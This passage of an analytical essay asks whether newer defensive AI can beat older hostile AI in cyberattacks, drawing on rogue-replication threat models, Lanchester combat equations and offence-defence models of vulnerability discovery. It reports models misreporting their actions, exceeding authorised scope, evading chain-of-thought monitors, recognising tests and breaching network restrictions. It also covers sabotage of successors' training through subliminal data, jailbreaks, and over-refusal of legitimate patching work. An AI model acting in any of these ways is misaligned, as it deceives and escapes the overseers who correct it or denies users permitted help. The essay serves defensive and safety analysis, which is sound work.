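The tests behind these figures don't include an opponent, so having 5.9 times the task length of another model doesn't mean a model is 5.9 times as good at beating it. The two ranges in AISI's May analysis were small networks with no defenders, and the model started with access to them. A real attacker may have to work slowly and quietly, and a test that doesn't penalise noise can't measure how well a model does that.

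The measure is rough even without an opponent. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but find it easy to finish others that people find hard. AISI also has only six tasks of eight hours or more, so a few unusual tasks could change the result.

An attacker also gains little from having more capability than an attack requires. Suppose an attack on the clinic would take a human expert two hours. An old model that can finish tasks that take an expert four hours will probably manage it, and a new one that can finish 24-hour tasks would add little. Giving the clinic the new model helps only if it can find the flaw in time for someone to patch it, spot the intrusion or repair the damage.

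On a task near the limit of what models can do, a modest difference between them can instead decide the outcome. GPT-6 Astra always solved Zero Energy, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No single multiplier describes both cases, so knowing how many months one AI lags another isn't enough to predict which would win.

### How a hostile system could keep up

Human operators can keep up most easily, because they can connect their agent's software to a better model when one appears. A criminal who began with GLM-5.2 in June 2026 could have expected the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and Axios reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls. Another open model that might be stronger was due in November. The criminal would have had a new model to try every month or two without stealing anything.

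In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, but never got past those on Anthropic's own Claude models. Anyone with GLM-5.3's weights can also remove its safeguards, which is one reason AISI calls the risk of misuse persistent and irreversible.

An escaped AI with its own aims would find it harder than criminals would to upgrade to a newer model. It could download an open-weight model like anyone else, and it might be able to steal a closed one, but the newer model wouldn't share its aims. If it handed over control, it might fail to achieve those aims. If it only used the newer model as a tool, it would have to supervise a system more capable than itself. An AI that cares only about a narrow goal might accept this risk, but the risk is a reason to expect some escaped AIs to go longer without upgrading than criminals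 would.

More computing power can make up for some of the lag, even if the weights never change. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At Lyptus's pace of 5.7 months per doubling, that 3.4-fold increase would otherwise take about ten months of progress ($5.7 \times \log_2 3.4 \approx 10$). An attacker with an old model could therefore match a rival with a newer one by using five times as many tokens. Defenders can use more tokens too, and AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits.

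Training a new model from scratch is much harder, because an AI hiding from the authorities would struggle to conceal the tens of thousands of chips it takes. Further training of an existing model takes less computing power. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking by letting it practise finding flaws in controlled environments, and a hostile group could try the same on a smaller scale, though it isn't clear how much it would gain.

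Another cheap method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 does well on general tests but badly at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so few of the copied answers would have taught that skill. This is unproven, but if it's right, safeguards on closed models also keep imitators further behind at hacking than at other things.

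### Copying itself instead of improving

An AI that can't improve might still multiply. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, METR described AI agents that get loose, earn money (for example through online fraud), buy or hijack computing power, and use it to run more copies of themselves. METR saw no decisive barrier to their reaching a large population that the authorities would struggle to shut down. Models in late 2024 weren't reliable enough to do this, so METR was describing what more capable agents might do. According to AISI, models completed hour-long software tasks less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by 2025.

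AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tests the steps an AI would need to replicate itself in this scenario: getting money and computing power, copying the weights out, starting new copies and keeping them running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of 20 when AISI counted only the hardest versions. Models could copy weights out past simple security, but had trouble passing identity checks at cloud companies and keeping their copies running dependably.

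*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) went further and found that models could break into another machine and set up a working copy of themselves there without human help. Such copies might not survive in the wild, where administrators notice strange traffic and suitable hardware is scarce. But models are improving fastest at the hacking part, as Zero Energy suggests.

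A hostile AI doesn't become less outdated just by spreading. A thousand copies of a frozen model are all equally out of date, so the question is whether their number can make up for their lower quality.

### Numbers against quality

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out equations for this trade-off during the First World War. Suppose that $x$ copies of an older AI fight $y$ copies of a newer one, that each newer copy is twice as effective, and that $c$ is the rate at which one older copy disables its opponents. If every copy on each side can attack any opponent at any time, the losses follow Lanchester's square law:

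$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -2cy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -cx.$$

Under these equations, $x^2 - 2y^2$ stays constant during the fight. The two sides are evenly matched when it is zero, which happens when $x = \sqrt{2}\,y \approx 1.41y$, so about 141 older copies can match 100 newer ones that are twice as good. Numbers matter this much because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's attacks over more targets.

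The linear law applies if the fight is a series of one-against-one duels, or if each side has to search for opponents it can't see. Losses then depend on the numbers on both sides:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -2cxy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -cxy.$$

Now $x - 2y$ stays constant, so the older side needs exactly twice as many copies to match the newer side. Extra copies help less because they have to wait their turn in a duel, and they give the enemy more targets to find in a search.

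For software agents, the square law might fit an open fight in which both sides know the addresses of each other's machines and all the agents can act at once, for example by knocking servers offline or locking accounts. The linear law might fit a fight at a gateway that handles one intruder at a time, or one between two groups of hidden agents hunting each other across the internet.

The likeliest case is probably a mixture. A clinic's servers have public addresses, but the copies attacking them are hidden. In 1962 Seymour Deitchman used equations of this kind to describe guerrilla war. If defenders find hidden copies at a rate $hxy$, and hidden copies disable defenders at a rate $cx$, the sides are evenly matched when

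$$x = \frac{h}{2c}\,y^2.$$

If $h$ is very small because the copies are hard to find, a few copies can match a large defending force. But if the defenders double the number of agents searching, the attackers need four times as many copies to match them. Better detection increases $h$, so here it helps the defenders even if their agents don't fight any better.

Prices affect how many copies each side can afford. AISI estimated that a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so the price of one Opus run buys 1.85 GLM-5.2 runs. Suppose an attacker had that price advantage, but the defender's AI was twice as effective. With equal budgets, the attacker would win under the square law, which requires 1.41 times as many copies to offset the defender's advantage, but lose under the linear law, which requires twice as many. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese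 open-weight model, did worse on the range than GLM-5.2 but cost only $1.19 a run, so the price of one Opus run buys 71 of its runs.

Lanchester's equations assume that a disabled unit stays out of action, but anyone who still has an AI's weights can replace a deleted copy. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses in a way that human soldiers don't, so a single detection rule might catch all of them.

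For many break-ins, the useful calculation is the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, an older AISI range, in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the best models. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, at least one of nine succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9^9 \approx 61\%$, about the same as one attempt by a leading model. An attacker can fail eight times and try again if nobody is watching, but alert staff may stop it after the first failure. Repeated attempts also don't help if each has no chance of success, as may have been the case for GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy.

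## Whether the newer AI works for the defenders

A hostile AI's lag matters only if its intended victims can get a newer model, the model is loyal to them, and the law and the developer's safeguards leave it free enough to defend them.

### The head start that defenders should have

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a reason to expect that leading developers will reach dangerous capabilities before attackers do. Training an AI to a given standard gets cheaper over time, because chips improve and developers find more efficient methods. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If $f_t(i)$ is the performance that an investment of $i$ dollars buys in year $t$, then

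$$f_{t+1}(i) > f_t(i).$$

Over time, more people can therefore afford any given level of performance, and the same budget buys a better model. The developers who spend the most reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. By the time smaller developers reach the same capabilities, the biggest spenders have better models, which they can use to protect everyone else. For example, they could find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

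We can extend this model slightly to estimate how long the head start might be. Suppose the cost of a capability halves every $H$ months. A group with $1/N$ of the leader's budget then reaches that capability $H \log_2 N$ months after the leader. The image classifier's cost halved about every 6.3 months, and at that pace a group with a hundredth of the leader's budget would trail by about three and a half years.

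In practice, criminals trail defenders by only a few months. Pilz and colleagues point out that when a developer publishes a model's weights, or has them stolen, others no longer have to pay to train the model. The defenders' head start then depends on how soon a well-funded company gives away a comparable model.

The head start also helps less as models approach the point where extra performance no longer improves results on real tasks, because smaller developers then catch up. In biology, it may help little even without such a limit, since a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. Also, a leading developer may not notice a dangerous capability until after releasing the model.

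In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, calls the time between a capability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available an adaptation buffer. During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner thinks governments can't permanently stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The level of performance an AI needs to help a novice hack a power grid is fixed, so building one that reaches it keeps getting cheaper, and a ban would have to become more and more invasive to keep up.

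The buffer starts when people can clearly forecast a capability and ends when attackers can get it. Developers can lengthen it by delaying the release of weights, and testers can lengthen it by looking for early signs of the capability. If testers find that a capability is two months away, and open-weight models have it five months after the first frontier model does, defenders have a buffer of seven months.

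Much of the preparation that Toner suggests doesn't need AI, such as training staff at power companies or stockpiling protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly recommend reducing the expected harm from a capability once it has spread, instead of relying only on limits to who has it. Toner thinks using newer AI against older AI can work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one part of a larger effort.

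She has doubts about the larger effort too, because the buffer may be too short for infrastructure companies to overhaul their security, and someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control. The buffer therefore gives more reason for optimism about criminals using System A than about System A pursuing its own aims.

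### Who gets the newest models

In 2026, developers staged the release of the models that were best at hacking so that defenders could use them first. Anthropic invited 50 partners to try Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. According to IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*, in June it announced places for about 150 more organisations, including security firms, open-source software providers and the US government, all of which had to pass a security check.

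OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed it as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Paying subscribers got it within days of the first selected customers. The public version reviews code and writes patches but won't produce proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that show a flaw is real. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI planned to relax some of these limits for trusted users through a programme called Daybreak.

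People can benefit from the best AI without having access to it. Every Firefox user stood to gain from repairs to the flaws GPT-6 Cyber found. The clinic with the leaky website would be safer even if only the company that wrote its software had the best AI. But the clinic would still have to install the patch, and nobody at the software company would notice if the clinic had also left an old server open to the internet.

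Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told IT Brew that it is unclear how much organisations with fewer resources will benefit. Finding flaws has become much easier, but fixing them is still slow, especially for companies that run critical infrastructure. She also asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI should decide who gets invited.

Price is becoming less of a barrier. By late October, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model that also meets the Critical threshold, at $1 per million input tokens, half the price of the model it replaced (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). Terra has the same protections as Astra, so a small clinic could afford it but couldn't use all of its abilities. The clinic probably also lacks anyone who can check the model's repairs.

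Defenders can also lose access because of where they live. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft not yet peer reviewed, describes one such case. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Reports suggest that someone had found a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

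Two weeks later, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Users abroad got Fable back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Businesses and governments in allied countries had lost access to it without warning, while anyone attacking them with an open-weight model could keep using that model. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight.

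Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a leading AI developer negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. The fallback is sensible, but a defender who relies on it has the same model as the criminals and loses the advantage of a newer one.

The harm from losing access is probably still modest. Woodward and Rogoyski say the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A clinic that fixes these weaknesses without Mythos is likely to be safer than one that has Mythos and ignores them. Woodward and Rogoyski expect dependence on foreign models to matter more as the models improve.

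### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A newer model may be of little use to defenders if it is unreliable, even if it isn't hostile. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but canceled the release in late September after internal tests. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessors and wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. It also continued with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

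The same model was better at completing complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the work is done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

Defenders need a persistent agent that also protects their data and reports its actions accurately. When hunting an intruder, it shouldn't give up at the first obstacle. But if it sends the clinic's patient letters to an outside service for analysis and leaves that out of its report, it has caused a second breach that the defenders may not know about.

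GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a newer model can be more capable and less trustworthy than the one before, though it wasn't hostile in the way that an escaped AI with its own aims would be. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had seemed to be an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This was the company's own test of one kind of overreach, so it didn't prove that GPT-6 Astra would stay within bounds elsewhere.

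OpenAI did catch the problem before release, and defenders could keep using GPT-6 Astra until GPT-6.2 replaced it in November. But this only works if the tests are reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that it was also better, in some tests, at evading checks on its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of loyalty and good conduct, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

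Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expects these checks will soon be of little use where they matter most, though he thinks they can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, passing is weak evidence of how it will behave on the clinic's network. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

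### How an older model could corrupt a newer one

A developer may catch a flaw in one model and still pass it on, because older models now help build their successors. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. In September, it said Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The 26% figure is rough because it relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

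OpenAI describes the danger in its GPT-6.2 safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes. A model could alter the tests researchers rely on, write unsuitable training data, put vulnerabilities into research software or give misleading accounts of experiments. Any of these might look like ordinary work and do no harm at the time, but could compromise later models if it got past automated checks and human reviewers.

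Suppose that before anyone suspects System A, it writes the program that scores System B for honesty. A bug makes the program skip every case in which B used an outside tool and didn't report it. The researchers see a high score and keep training B the same way. Defenders then install B, which has a good safety record but still fails to report some of its tool use. The result for them is the same whether A planted the bug or made a mistake. OpenAI describes this as a risk to guard against, not as something that has happened.

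Training data can also carry a flaw that nobody would find by reading it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. Training a copy on numbers from a model that researchers had made malicious also made the copy more malicious, even after they had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

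The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different base models, the networks that pre-training produces. This limits the danger, but successive versions of a product often share a base model. Engadget reports that OpenAI will keep using GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions of GPT-6, while rewarding correct behaviour in further training and looking for the cause of the problem. If OpenAI trained one of those versions on data generated by GPT-6.1 Astra, some of GPT-6.1 Astra's habits might carry over. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this.

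Developers can reduce the risk by using a model built on a different base model to write the data or check the code. This would guard against hidden traits in the numbers, though it might still miss a well-disguised bug. It would also fail if the AI systems cooperated against the people relying on them.

### What the law allows a defensive AI to do

Even a loyal AI has to follow rules that a hostile one can ignore. In *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin argue that the owners of an AI that does what they want must obey the law and are liable if the AI breaks it. A hostile AI can spread to any server it can hack, manipulate people, and use money from hacked accounts to hire helpers. They suggest that LeCun's "good AI" might not be allowed to stop the bad one.

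They identify five kinds of organisation that could run a defensive AI:

| Who runs it | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' own systems | Few legal options beyond its clients' servers |
| Police | Act against an AI that breaks the law | Only on the state's territory, and only after a crime |
| Army | Act abroad under the law of war | Usually not against its own citizens, and it may start a war |
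| Security service | Operate in secret, at home or abroad | Other states may retaliate if they find out |
| Government itself | Whatever the constitution allows | The constitution |

These limits could matter a great deal for Systems A and B. A might copy itself onto the clinic's server, a hijacked home computer nearby and a rented server in another country. A security company could use B to clean the clinic's server straight away, but to clean the home computer, B would need its owner's consent or help from the police. Cleaning the foreign server would take cooperation from that country's authorities, or a secret operation that might cause a diplomatic crisis. A needs no permission to get onto these machines, and it can keep copying itself while B waits.

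Barten and Martin say that, in return, defenders may have lawful access to money, manpower, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, depending on who runs the AI. These advantages could be large. The police can ask a hosting company to disconnect A's rented server, and a software company can send a patch to millions of customers at once, while A has to break into machines or trick people. Barten and Martin don't claim to know which side gains more overall.

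Stopping an AI is legally simpler when its owner wants it stopped, as the owner usually would after an escape. It is harder when the owner wants the AI to take power or doesn't think it is dangerous. Then perhaps only a police AI could intervene, and only after the other AI had broken a law. If an AI could gain power entirely by lawful persuasion, the police would have no grounds to act.

Governments could give defensive AIs more freedom, but Barten and Martin warn that looser rules could themselves threaten citizens and might be hard to pass. Looser rules would also make any hidden flaw in a defensive AI more dangerous, so the case for them depends on how far people can trust the AI.

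### When safeguards refuse the defenders

Developers set limits on their models beyond what the law requires, and these can stop honest users as well as criminals. To find out whether the missing check on the clinic's website is serious, a security tester might write a program that exploits it, as a thief would, and the two may send the model the same request.

A thief can also lie to the AI about the purpose of the work. In 2025, a group that Anthropic identified as sponsored by the Chinese state told Anthropic's coding agent that the work was defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, and the group broke into a few of them, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

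Newer safeguards are stricter. In one cyber test, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it complied about a fifth as often (Fortune, 2026). But Fortune adds that Astra may also refuse legitimate work, such as a request to find and patch a flaw, by mistaking it for an attack. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in July, has complained of such refusals.

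OpenAI tightened the limits again with GPT-6.2. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own test on recent flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI concedes that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks, and that the new limits restrict some legitimate research. At launch, it planned to offer a version with fewer refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group called Daybreak Red.

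The limits hold back attackers who depend on closed models, which may well justify them, but they don't stop attackers who use open-weight models whose safeguards are easy to remove. Against those attackers, the $d$ in the toy inequality $d - a > k$ should be the capability of the defender's model with its safeguards on, not its score in lab tests with them off. If B is 15 points better than A, but its refusals lower an ordinary defender's score by 10 points, the usable lead is only 5 points. In November, a clinic's security contractor without special approval might have been better off keeping the older Astra.

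## The offence-defence balance and what greater capability does to it

In the toy inequality $d - a > k$, $k$ is the attacker's advantage when both sides are equally capable. If refusals cut a defender's lead from 15 points to 5, the defender can still hold off the attacker only if $k$ is below 5. Scholars of war have debated a similar quantity, the offence-defence balance, since the 1970s, and some of their models suggest that it changes as both sides improve.

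### What the balance measures

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the idea of an offence-defence balance in 1978. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, recount that he suggested comparing attack with defence in two ways, by what each side gets for its spending and by how much a country gains from striking first. Most later writers have looked only at spending. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $1 million and an attacker must spend $3 million to win, the balance is 3.

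Critics had complained that nobody could measure the balance, and the definition only partly solves this problem. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs vary by a factor of a million. The ratio also depends on who is fighting and what they want. A state agency may get into a bank on a budget that would be too small for a teenager. Stealing one letter from the clinic costs much less than keeping the clinic offline for a month. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore define each balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors.

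Lohn, who studies cybersecurity at Georgetown University, goes further and doubts that a single balance can or even should be defined. He thinks the useful question is whether AI shifts the balance, and in which direction. This seems right, since people can sometimes tell that attacks have become easier without knowing how easy they were before.

### Why growth can favour attackers first and defenders later

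Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance changes as both sides invest more. They invert the fraction, dividing the defender's investment by the least the attacker must invest to reach a chosen level of success, so a larger number means an easier attack.

One of their models is of an invasion across a border with ten crossings, each with room for one unit of troops. The defender can't tell where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker masses its troops and loses two units for every defending unit it meets.

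If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each crossing, and $1 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.8$ units break through. With three units each, the attacker can fill three crossings, and $3 \times (1 - 0.6) = 1.2$ units break through. With five units each, the two armies are still equal, but the defender now has half a unit at each crossing, which is just enough to stop a full unit, so nothing gets through.

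Their model of the search for zero-days behaves similarly. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws, and that the attacker's effort uncovers $A$ of them and the defender's effort uncovers $D$. If the two searches are unrelated, the number of flaws that the attacker can expect to hold and the defender to have missed is

$$E[S] = A \cdot \frac{N - D}{N}.$$

If an attacker and a defender search independently for the same 100 flaws with equal effort, and each finds 10, the attacker will on average hold 9 that the defender has missed. That number rises to 25 when each finds 50, then falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to none when each finds them all. At low effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so more searching mostly gives the attacker more to use. At high effort, the defender has found nearly all the flaws.

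This pattern appears whenever four conditions hold: a defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there, the defender can cover every point with enough investment, the attacker can find gaps until then, and an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and 20% of them miss, two of ten missiles get through, and twenty of a hundred. To stop them all, the defender would need so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way. More investment on both sides then helps the attacker.

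Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better bug-finding tools as extra investment by both sides, because the same money buys more discoveries. They expect this investment to help attackers up to some point, and defenders beyond it if they come to find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear. Their formula leaves out new flaws. Developers add code every day, much of it now written by AI, so defenders may have to keep finding nearly all of their flaws to stay past that point.

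### An example with 100 flaws

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the model works. Suppose the clinic's software has 100 flaws. The attacker's AI finds each one with probability $a$ and the defender's AI with probability $d$, independently of each other. (Here $a$ and $d$ are probabilities, not the capability scores of the toy inequality.) The chance that the attacker holds at least one flaw the defender missed is

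$$P = 1 - \bigl(1 - a(1-d)\bigr)^{100}.$$

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Average number of flaws only the attacker holds | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1 | 63% |
| 2% | 95% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 20% | 95% | 1 | 63% |

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed. If the attacker's AI finds 2% of the flaws, a defender who upgrades from finding half of them to finding 95% cuts the risk of a breach from 63% to 10%. If the attacker then upgrades to finding 20%, the risk returns to 63%, although the defender's AI still finds almost five times as many flaws. The defender would have to find 99.5% of them to get the risk back to 10%. So if the two searches are independent, the more capable side can lose more often than it wins.

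The balance has still moved in the defender's favour. When the defender finds 50 of 100 flaws, the attacker needs to find only 2 to expect one unpatched flaw, a 25th of the defender's effort. When the defender finds 95, the attacker needs to find 20, about a fifth. When the defender finds 99, the attacker needs to find all 100. An attacker whose budget or AI grows fast enough can keep up for a long time, but not for ever.

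If both sides have the same skill $s$, the average number of flaws only the attacker holds is $100s(1-s)$:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number only the attacker holds | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The risk is highest at $s = 0.5$ and hardly falls until $s$ is close to 1. As both sides go from 50% to 90%, the attacker's stock of usable flaws falls from 25 to 9, but the attacker is still almost certain to have at least one. This counts against the strong version of the argument, in which the newer AI always wins. The weak version holds up better, because an attacker with fewer flaws can probably do less damage.

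### When both sides find the same flaws

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the two searches are independent. Let $m$ be the share of the attacker's finds that the defender misses. The formula becomes

$$P = 1 - (1 - am)^{100}.$$

Under independence, $m$ is $1 - d$. If the newer AI finds everything that the older one can find, $m$ is zero and so is the risk, however many flaws the software has. The contest premise requires $m$ to be close to zero. If an attacker finds 20% of the flaws, the defender must miss fewer than about one in 390 of those finds to keep the attacker's chance of holding an unpatched flaw below 5%.

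Human hackers find the same flaws far less often. In the 2017 RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Over the 14 years the collection covered, the overlap was 40%. Governments care about the overlap because a flaw that rivals are unlikely to find is safer to keep secret, as The Intercept (2017) explains.

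*Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier on Security, 2017) gives a higher estimate, with 15 to 20% of flaws found independently at least twice within a year. For Android flaws, the rate was 13.9% after 60 days and over 21% after 120. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the RAND collection consisted of secret exploits, which may be harder for others to find. If an attacker holds 20 flaws, outsiders would find about one within a year at RAND's rate, and three or four at the higher rate.

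AI systems seem to find the same flaws far more often. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, the Linux kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) wrote in April 2026 that different groups were reporting the same flaw within a few days, before the developers could merge a fix. He was replying to Clemens Lang, who had seen such duplicates from independent groups using language models. Lang said they supported the view of another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, that people should treat any flaw a language model finds as already public.

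*PROBE* (2026) supports this with measurements of ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna nine times over the same software. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that Luna found in all nine runs, and a 5% chance of finding one that Luna never found. For the median type of bug, the share of another run's bugs that a Luna run also found was 6.3 times the share it found of the bugs that human maintainers had fixed.

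Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that more overlap favours the defender, and suggested in 2019 that automated tools might overlap more than people do. But their model and the formula above treat a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. If attackers and defenders find the same flaw in the same week, an attacker can still use it until the clinic installs the patch.

Two searches can overlap heavily and still each find flaws the other misses, even when both use the same model. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers had Claude Mythos Preview search 15 open-source projects in two ways. Agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum and chose their own targets found 266, using about four times as many tokens. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the larger search missed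 9 of the 21.

By those figures, the larger search found about 57% of the flaws that the other search found, which is close to the detection rate at which risk peaks in the equal-skill table. The figures also give a rough estimate of how many flaws remained, using capture-recapture, the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. About 133 of the 266 flaws were in the core code that both searches covered. If the searches were independent, that code had about $133 \times 21/12 \approx 230$ flaws that this model could find. The two searches together had found about 140, which leaves about 90. The true number is probably higher, because both searches would have favoured flaws that are easy to find.

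Models miss some flaws by chance. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests models on 95 real flaws that AI had discovered earlier. On average, one search by a model found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four identical searches combined. Four leading models searching once each found 68 flaws together, slightly more than the 65 that the best model found in four searches. Forty searches by ten models found 84. A defender should therefore search several times, preferably with several models.

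*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a newer AI finds everything an older one can. Researchers tested eight AI agents on software changes that had introduced known vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 58 that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 Sol found. This is much closer to the newer model finding everything the older one did than to the two finding vulnerabilities independently. But even one missed vulnerability can be enough for an attacker if it is in a system they want to enter.

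Defenders can also run the older model themselves at little cost. If System A is loose and defenders have a copy, they can use it to search their own software and patch the flaws it finds, then use System B to look for the rest. This wouldn't catch everything, since A finds different flaws from run to run, but it targets the ones A is most likely to exploit. It works less well when the attacker is using an older model that the defenders can't identify.

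All eight agents together still missed 23 of the vulnerabilities, far more than they would have if their errors were independent. So AI systems also share blind spots. A human expert, or an AI trained very differently, could find flaws that current models would miss however long they searched. The test contains only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found, so it can't account for those nobody has found.

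Weaker models find far fewer flaws, which lowers $a$. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models three attempts each at six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 identified the right flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 and the open-weight Kimi K2 in none. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), the best of seven models found 116 distinct flaws in the core of Windows, while the three open-weight models found 13 to 19 each on equal budgets. Against an attacker with 16 flaws, however, whether the defender has found those 16 matters more than its total of 116.

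### Many attackers against layered defences

A flaw doesn't usually take an attacker all the way to the patients' records. The attacker may next have to steal a password, then avoid an alarm, then work around an account's limited permissions. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models what happens when AI lets very many attackers try different ways through such layers.

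In his simplest version, each layer fails with probability $p$, there are $n$ layers, and attackers make $N$ independent attempts. The chance that at least one attempt gets through every layer is

$$L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N.$$

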